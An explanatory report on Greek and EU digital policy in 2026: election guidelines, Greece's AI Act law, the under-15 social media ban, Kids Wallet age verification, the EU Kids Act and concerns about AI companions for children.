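Papastergiou asked the Commission to update its election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Several member states, including Greece, vote in 2027. The existing guidelines date from 2024 and advise the largest platforms and search engines on how to reduce risks to elections, including those from generative AI. He wanted better protection for candidates, safeguards against manipulation and foreign interference, and full compliance by the platforms. Cyprus supported action against disinformation and deepfakes and said the protections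 have to work in smaller languages, including Greek.

The Commission could update the guidelines quickly, because they need no vote in the Council or the Parliament. But Greece must hold an election by about mid-2027, and platforms would need some months to change their systems, so the Commission would have to start almost immediately for the update to help in that election.

### Greece's own law

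On 4 June 2026 Papastergiou said Greece would be one of the first four or five countries to bring the AI Act into national law, and he expected a vote that month, according to Capital.gr (2026). Parliament passed the law in mid-July, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming national enforcement authorities. Denmark and Italy had legislated in 2025, but if Greece was among the first five, most member states were late by almost a year or more.

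The outside organisations that gave evidence to the parliamentary committee on 10 July accepted that Greece needed the law. Δούνης reported that their proposals dealt mainly with specialist staff, incentives and working conditions. Papastergiou replied that the government could not simply give the organisations more responsibilities. He promised to look immediately at ways to support their work, including incentives, and said he was also concerned about training.

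He accepted the criticism in his reply, but a promise in committee does not guarantee funding. The authorities also have to compete with private companies for a small pool of technology workers. Any delay to the high-risk rules at least gives the authorities more time to hire.

The Commission is responsible for general-purpose models, so Greek regulators, however well staffed, could not have achieved what Papastergiou asked for in December.

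### Mitsotakis in Dublin

The ministers' debate at the Council on 1 December followed on from an informal meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026. That meeting covered AI and support for Ukraine, according to the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026). The leaders were joined by Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. The AI discussion was about how Europe could build up its AI industry responsibly, Euronews (2026) reported.

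Mitsotakis told reporters as he arrived that he wanted all Greek civil servants to be "familiar with the basic principles of Artificial Intelligence" within three to four years, and that AI could raise productivity in the public sector, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). A short online course might meet that modest standard, but reaching everyone will be hard because the Greek state employs several hundred thousand people. The target also falls in late 2029 or 2030, well after the present government's term ends.

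In Dublin he particularly emphasized using AI to make public contracts more transparent, which he said would also save money, and he intended to put the subject on the European agenda during Greece's Council presidency. An AI system could, for example, compare thousands of tenders and flag those with a single bidder or an unusual price. This is a realistic theme for a presidency because governments can exchange methods and data without a new law. Nine months earlier, in New Delhi, he had raised a different procurement issue, complaining that the rules were too slow for buying AI.

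Mitsotakis also warned that AI raised questions that needed answers, and mentioned its effects on the labour market and education. Papastergiou has also spoken about jobs, but in his November remarks on training he treated AI mainly as a reason to fill vacancies.

At their EU meetings, Prime Minister Mitsotakis talked mostly about what the state could do with AI and how workers and pupils would cope, while Papastergiou talked about checking the companies that build it. Some of the difference comes from the setting. Leaders have only a few minutes with reporters at the door, whereas the ministers had AI security on their agenda, and what Mitsotakis told the other leaders in private may have been closer to Papastergiou's position. But in describing the presidency, Mitsotakis emphasized transparent procurement, while Papastergiou ended his remarks in Brussels by stressing the protection of democratic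 institutions, according to iNewsgr (2026).

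## What has Greece proposed to protect children from social media and AI companions?

Greece has pressed the EU since 2024 to make platforms check their users' ages and stop designing services that hook children. In June 2025 it led a proposal for a digital age of majority, a European minimum age for using social networks. It then passed its own law without waiting for the EU, barring children under 15 from social media starting on 1 January 2027. On AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner), Greece has so far supported a French and Spanish initiative but has not made a detailed proposal of its own.

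### The first appeals

Mitsotakis raised the subject first, calling for joint action in a speech at the UN General Assembly in September 2024. Papastergiou recalled the speech two years later in an interview with the state news agency.

The minister took the issue to the Telecommunications Council in Brussels that December. The date was almost certainly Friday 6 December, because he also had an introductory meeting with Henna Virkkunen, who had become an executive vice-president of the Commission on 1 December. He announced a national strategy to protect minors from "algorithmic addiction", iefimerida.gr reported, and said platforms had to show with measurable steps that they put safety before profit. The phrase refers to feeds that pick the next video based on what held a user's attention before. A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer a child watches.

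### The paper of June 2025

The Greek strategy had three parts: telling parents about existing controls, giving them the Kids Wallet app, and seeking new rules in Athens and Brussels. To seek EU rules, Greece wrote a paper with France and Spain. Brandstätter's *Social media must have age controls to protect minors* (2025) reported on it in mid-May, and Denmark, Cyprus and Slovenia had signed it by the time ministers met in Luxembourg on 6 June. The final text, the Council of the EU's *Protecting Minors from Online harms and risks* (2025), lists Papastergiou first among six ministers, and AFP's *New push in Europe to curb children's social media use* (2025) credited Greece with leading the proposal. The paper was an "any other business" item, so the Council took no decision on it.

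The ministers wanted every internet-connected device sold on the European market to come with age-check and parental-control software. They asked for a European "Digital Majority Age" for social networks. They also wanted binding European design rules to reduce hooks such as pop-ups, personalised profiles and autoplay videos.

They did not name an age or say what part parents' consent would play. When Papastergiou arrived in Luxembourg, he said the goal was for each state to do "whatever it thinks" about the limit, according to ANA-MPA's *Papastergiou*. This is hard to reconcile with a common age. If Greece chose 15 and Bulgaria 13, companies would still have to apply different rules in each country. But the vagueness probably made the paper easier to sign.

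Italy joined the signatories, although its deputy minister Valentino Valentini said a ban would not work without education, as Eunews (2025) reported. Croatia, Slovakia, Austria, Belgium and Germany supported the paper, and Sweden and the Netherlands partly supported it, according to ANA-MPA's *Meta supports Greek proposal for a unified digital majority age*. The twelve full supporters had more than two-thirds of the EU's population, enough to meet the Council's population requirement for passing a law, but they were three short of the 15 states also required.

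Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also endorsed a common age. It had some commercial reason to, since age checks built into phones would move much of the work to Apple and Google.

Virkkunen told the ministers that the Commission would introduce a "mini-wallet" for age checks that summer, similar to Kids Wallet. ANA-MPA's *Thirteen EU countries support Greek initiative for protecting young people* presented this as a direct response to Papastergiou. But the paper itself mentions that the Commission had already launched a mini-wallet pilot, so the Greek initiative can at most have sped it up.

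### The Jutland Declaration

Greece also signed the Jutland Declaration, a non-binding political text that digital ministers adopted at an informal meeting in Horsens, Denmark, on 10 October 2025. The Danish EU Presidency's *The Jutland Declaration* (2025) lists Papastergiou as the Greek signatory. Norway, Iceland and 25 EU members signed. Estonia and Belgium did not, according to MLex's *25 EU countries back Danish statement on stronger protection for children online* (2025), though Belgium had supported the Greek paper four months earlier.

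The signatories wanted to require social media and other risky services to verify age effectively without invading privacy. They called for action on endless scrolling, autoplay and "streaks", which reward a child for using an app every day, and for better regulation of some loot boxes, the random prizes sold in video games. They also suggested free parental controls, switched on by default, but did not want to shift responsibility to parents. They were more cautious than the Greek paper about the digital age of majority. They said only that "assessments" could help to find the right age, and supported a plan by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to consult experts.

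As evidence, the ministers cited a World Health Organization study that found problematic social media use among adolescents rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. The increase is substantial, but about nine in ten adolescents did not have the problem in 2022, which weakens the case for barring a whole age group.

The Greek government seems to have had doubts about a ban at the time. CADE's *EU nations back Danish plan to strengthen child protection online* listed Greece, Germany and Spain among the countries that wanted tighter protection but rejected outright bans. Greek ministers announced a ban six months later.

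### The ban on under-15s

The announcement came in early April 2026, after Mitsotakis told the New Delhi summit in February to expect a decision. The government had planned to bring the bill to parliament in August but delayed it by two months, Papastergiou said, because the Commission was preparing its own proposal. That same month, the French Constitutional Council struck down France's social media ban for under-15s, which gave Greece a chance to be the first EU country with such a ban.

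The Greek parliament passed the bill on 23 October, according to the parliamentary register cited in EconoTimes' *Greece Approves Bill to Restrict Social Media Access for Under-15s* (2026). Xinhua's *Greek parliament approves social media ban for under-15s from January* (2026) reported that platforms must verify ages and that companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

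The limit follows school year groups, not birthdays. Papastergiou explained that the law treats every child as born on 1 January of their birth year, so the ban will at first cover children born in 2013 or later, according to News.gr's *«Κόφτης» στα social media για παιδιά κάτω των 15 ετών* (2026). A child born on 31 December 2012 can have an account from the first day of the ban, aged 14 years and one day, while a child born a day later has to wait until January 2028. This gives classmates access at the same time, but it also lets in most 14-year-olds at the start of each year.

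Greece's parliament passed a social media ban for children under 15 before anyone had settled how platforms would check ages. Mitsotakis said the platforms had two and a half months to find a way to verify ages that protects privacy, according to Reuters' *Greece passes social media ban for children under 15* (2026). Greece is one of seven EU countries seeking a solution with the Commission.

### How Kids Wallet proves a child's age

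The government's preferred solution is Kids Wallet, an app that shows a platform only whether a user is above or below an age limit. Papastergiou said it can do this for 12, 13 or 15 without sharing the user's date of birth or any other identity details. He presented the app as an answer to the platforms' claim that they could not be sure how old a user was.

His assurance is about what the platform receives. A well-designed system should also prevent the Greek state from seeing which sites request information about a particular child, which requires separate safeguards.

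None of the app's described functions needs AI, although it appeared among the Greek AI exhibits at the Paris summit and a HuffPost Greece headline in November 2026 mentioned it alongside the use of AI against tax evasion. Comparing a date of birth with an age limit is simple arithmetic. A platform would need AI if it chose instead to estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, a method with its own errors, especially for children close to the limit.

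Papastergiou said that if parents use their own phone or identity card when a platform asks for proof, "then obviously we have failed". He accepted that children could get round the technical locks, and promised to propose extra measures to the platforms and the EU. Children could borrow an older sibling's phone, because the app verifies the wallet's owner but cannot check who is holding the phone. They might also avoid the Greek check by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

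The law requires platforms to verify users' ages but not to use the Kids Wallet app, although a News.gr headline called verification through the app compulsory. EconoTimes reported that providers may choose methods that are appropriate, proportionate and reliable.

### Objections and the government's reply

Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, has followed the plan through three successive bills. In May 2026 it and 24 other groups, including Amnesty International's Greek section and the Network for Children's Rights, sent Mitsotakis and his ministers a 19-page letter about the first version, which Homo Digitalis summarised on its website.

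The organisations' main privacy objection was that platforms would have to ask every user for proof of age to find those under 15, so adults would lose some anonymity too. TechRadar's *Greece passes under-15 social media ban* raised the same concern after the vote. The organisations also feared that families without modern devices or digital skills would be shut out, and that children would turn to VPNs or unregulated platforms where they would be less safe. They wanted the government to invest in education and make platforms safer for all users. They complained that the government had not properly consulted children or scientists, and had not published the recommendation of a health advisory committee that was reportedly wary of general bans.

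The scope of the first draft was also nearly backwards if the aim is to stop algorithms from keeping children at the screen. It could have covered Mastodon, a network of independently run servers without an addictive feed, while leaving out YouTube.

In October, Homo Digitalis objected that Kids Wallet was optional and called the bill "yet another publicity stunt" with no meaningful enforcement. The bill includes fines, so this is an exaggeration, at least on paper. The objection to an optional app also conflicts somewhat with the letter in May, which criticised mandatory identity checks. Making the app optional reduces the privacy problem but makes the ban easier to evade, so no version of the law could fully satisfy both complaints. The organisation has a better case on procedure, because the parliamentary committee did not invite it to give evidence even though opposition parties had nominated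 it.

The 25 organisations argued that the EU's Digital Services Act already regulates this area and that Greece could be taken to the EU's Court of Justice. Akis Skertsos, the minister of state, replied that the government was not deviating "in the slightest" from the European framework. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do allow national minimum ages that comply with EU law. Enforcement is a harder problem for Greece because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland and the Commission supervises the largest ones, so a Greek fine on one of them would very likely be challenged in court.

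Papastergiou defended the ban more broadly by arguing that children were being harmed now. He told parliament that it would have been easy to do nothing and "wait for the perfect European law". That is a fair argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that the ban will work. Asked how he would judge success, he named passing the law, informing parents, and helping children to see the real world. He conceded that Australia's earlier ban had not gone well, but none of his three tests is a number, such as hours of use or sleep, that could show in two years whether the Greek ban had done better.

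### The EU Kids Act

The EU Kids Act, a measure to protect children online, was still under negotiation in early December 2026. The Commission's proposal is broader than the Greek law because it also covers video platforms and games, but it is less strict for young teenagers. Papastergiou said it would let children aged 13 to 15 use some social media without personal accounts, for at most an hour a day, with a lock at night and no endless scrolling.

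Papastergiou said that the EU's approach was not really different from Greece's, and that Greek ideas had strongly influenced it. The Commission's age threshold of 15 and its method of verification do resemble what Greece wanted, though Denmark, France and Spain were pushing for similar measures. But a 13-year-old would have limited access under the Commission's plan and none under Greek law. Papastergiou accepted that Greece would probably have to amend parts of its law later. As an EU regulation, the Kids Act would override any conflicting Greek rules.

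Other governments have doubts. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia rejects age limits, several countries dislike the restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, and Germany and others are unhappy about making parents prove custody. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, had proposed closing social media and video platforms for at least eight hours a night to anyone who can't prove they are over 18. Adults would then also need an age check to watch videos during those hours. If the talks last beyond June 2027, Greece will have to broker the compromise as chair.

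### From social media to AI companions

In October, Papastergiou said he wanted the EU Kids Act to cover AI as well, because a child can ask a model anything and get any answer. At the Council on 1 December, he backed an initiative from France and Spain, supported by Denmark, on the safety of minors in the age of AI. According to Δούνης, he said the risks of AI companions and chatbots now extended beyond harmful content to emotional dependence, mental well-being and the way children form relationships. He wanted providers to be clearly responsible for identifying, assessing and limiting these risks when they design a system.

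A child can become dependent on an AI companion even if it never gives a harmful answer. It is available at any hour, remembers what the child told it and rarely disagrees. A lonely 13-year-old may come to prefer it to classmates, who take more effort to get along with. A provider could have the chatbot suggest breaks, refuse romantic role play with minors, direct a child in distress to a person, and avoid pleading when a child wants to leave. These are examples of what a design duty might include. Papastergiou did not list specific features in his reported remarks.

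The Greek ban probably won't cover AI companions, because it applies to social networking services, which connect users with one another, and a companion usually talks to one user alone. A child who loses an Instagram account in January could therefore spend the same hours with a chatbot. The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a child's age to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but a slowly growing attachment may never meet that threshold. The Act also requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot, but this is little help, since a child can become attached to something they know is a machine.

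Papastergiou called the Kids Act negotiations an important opportunity to add targeted rules alongside the AI Act, and again mentioned the digital age of majority and Kids Wallet. An age check could keep younger children off a companion app or switch them to a restricted version. But it wouldn't protect a 16-year-old who passes, so the design duties matter more here. Those duties would also be harder for regulators to test, because dependence builds up over weeks of conversation and isn't visible in a handful of answers.

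Mitsotakis has concentrated on social media. In Paris he mentioned AI-processed information as a danger to children's mental health. In Dublin in November he combined warnings about AI with a reminder of the January ban, according to HuffPost Greece. Papastergiou gave the specific warning about emotional dependence on chatbots.
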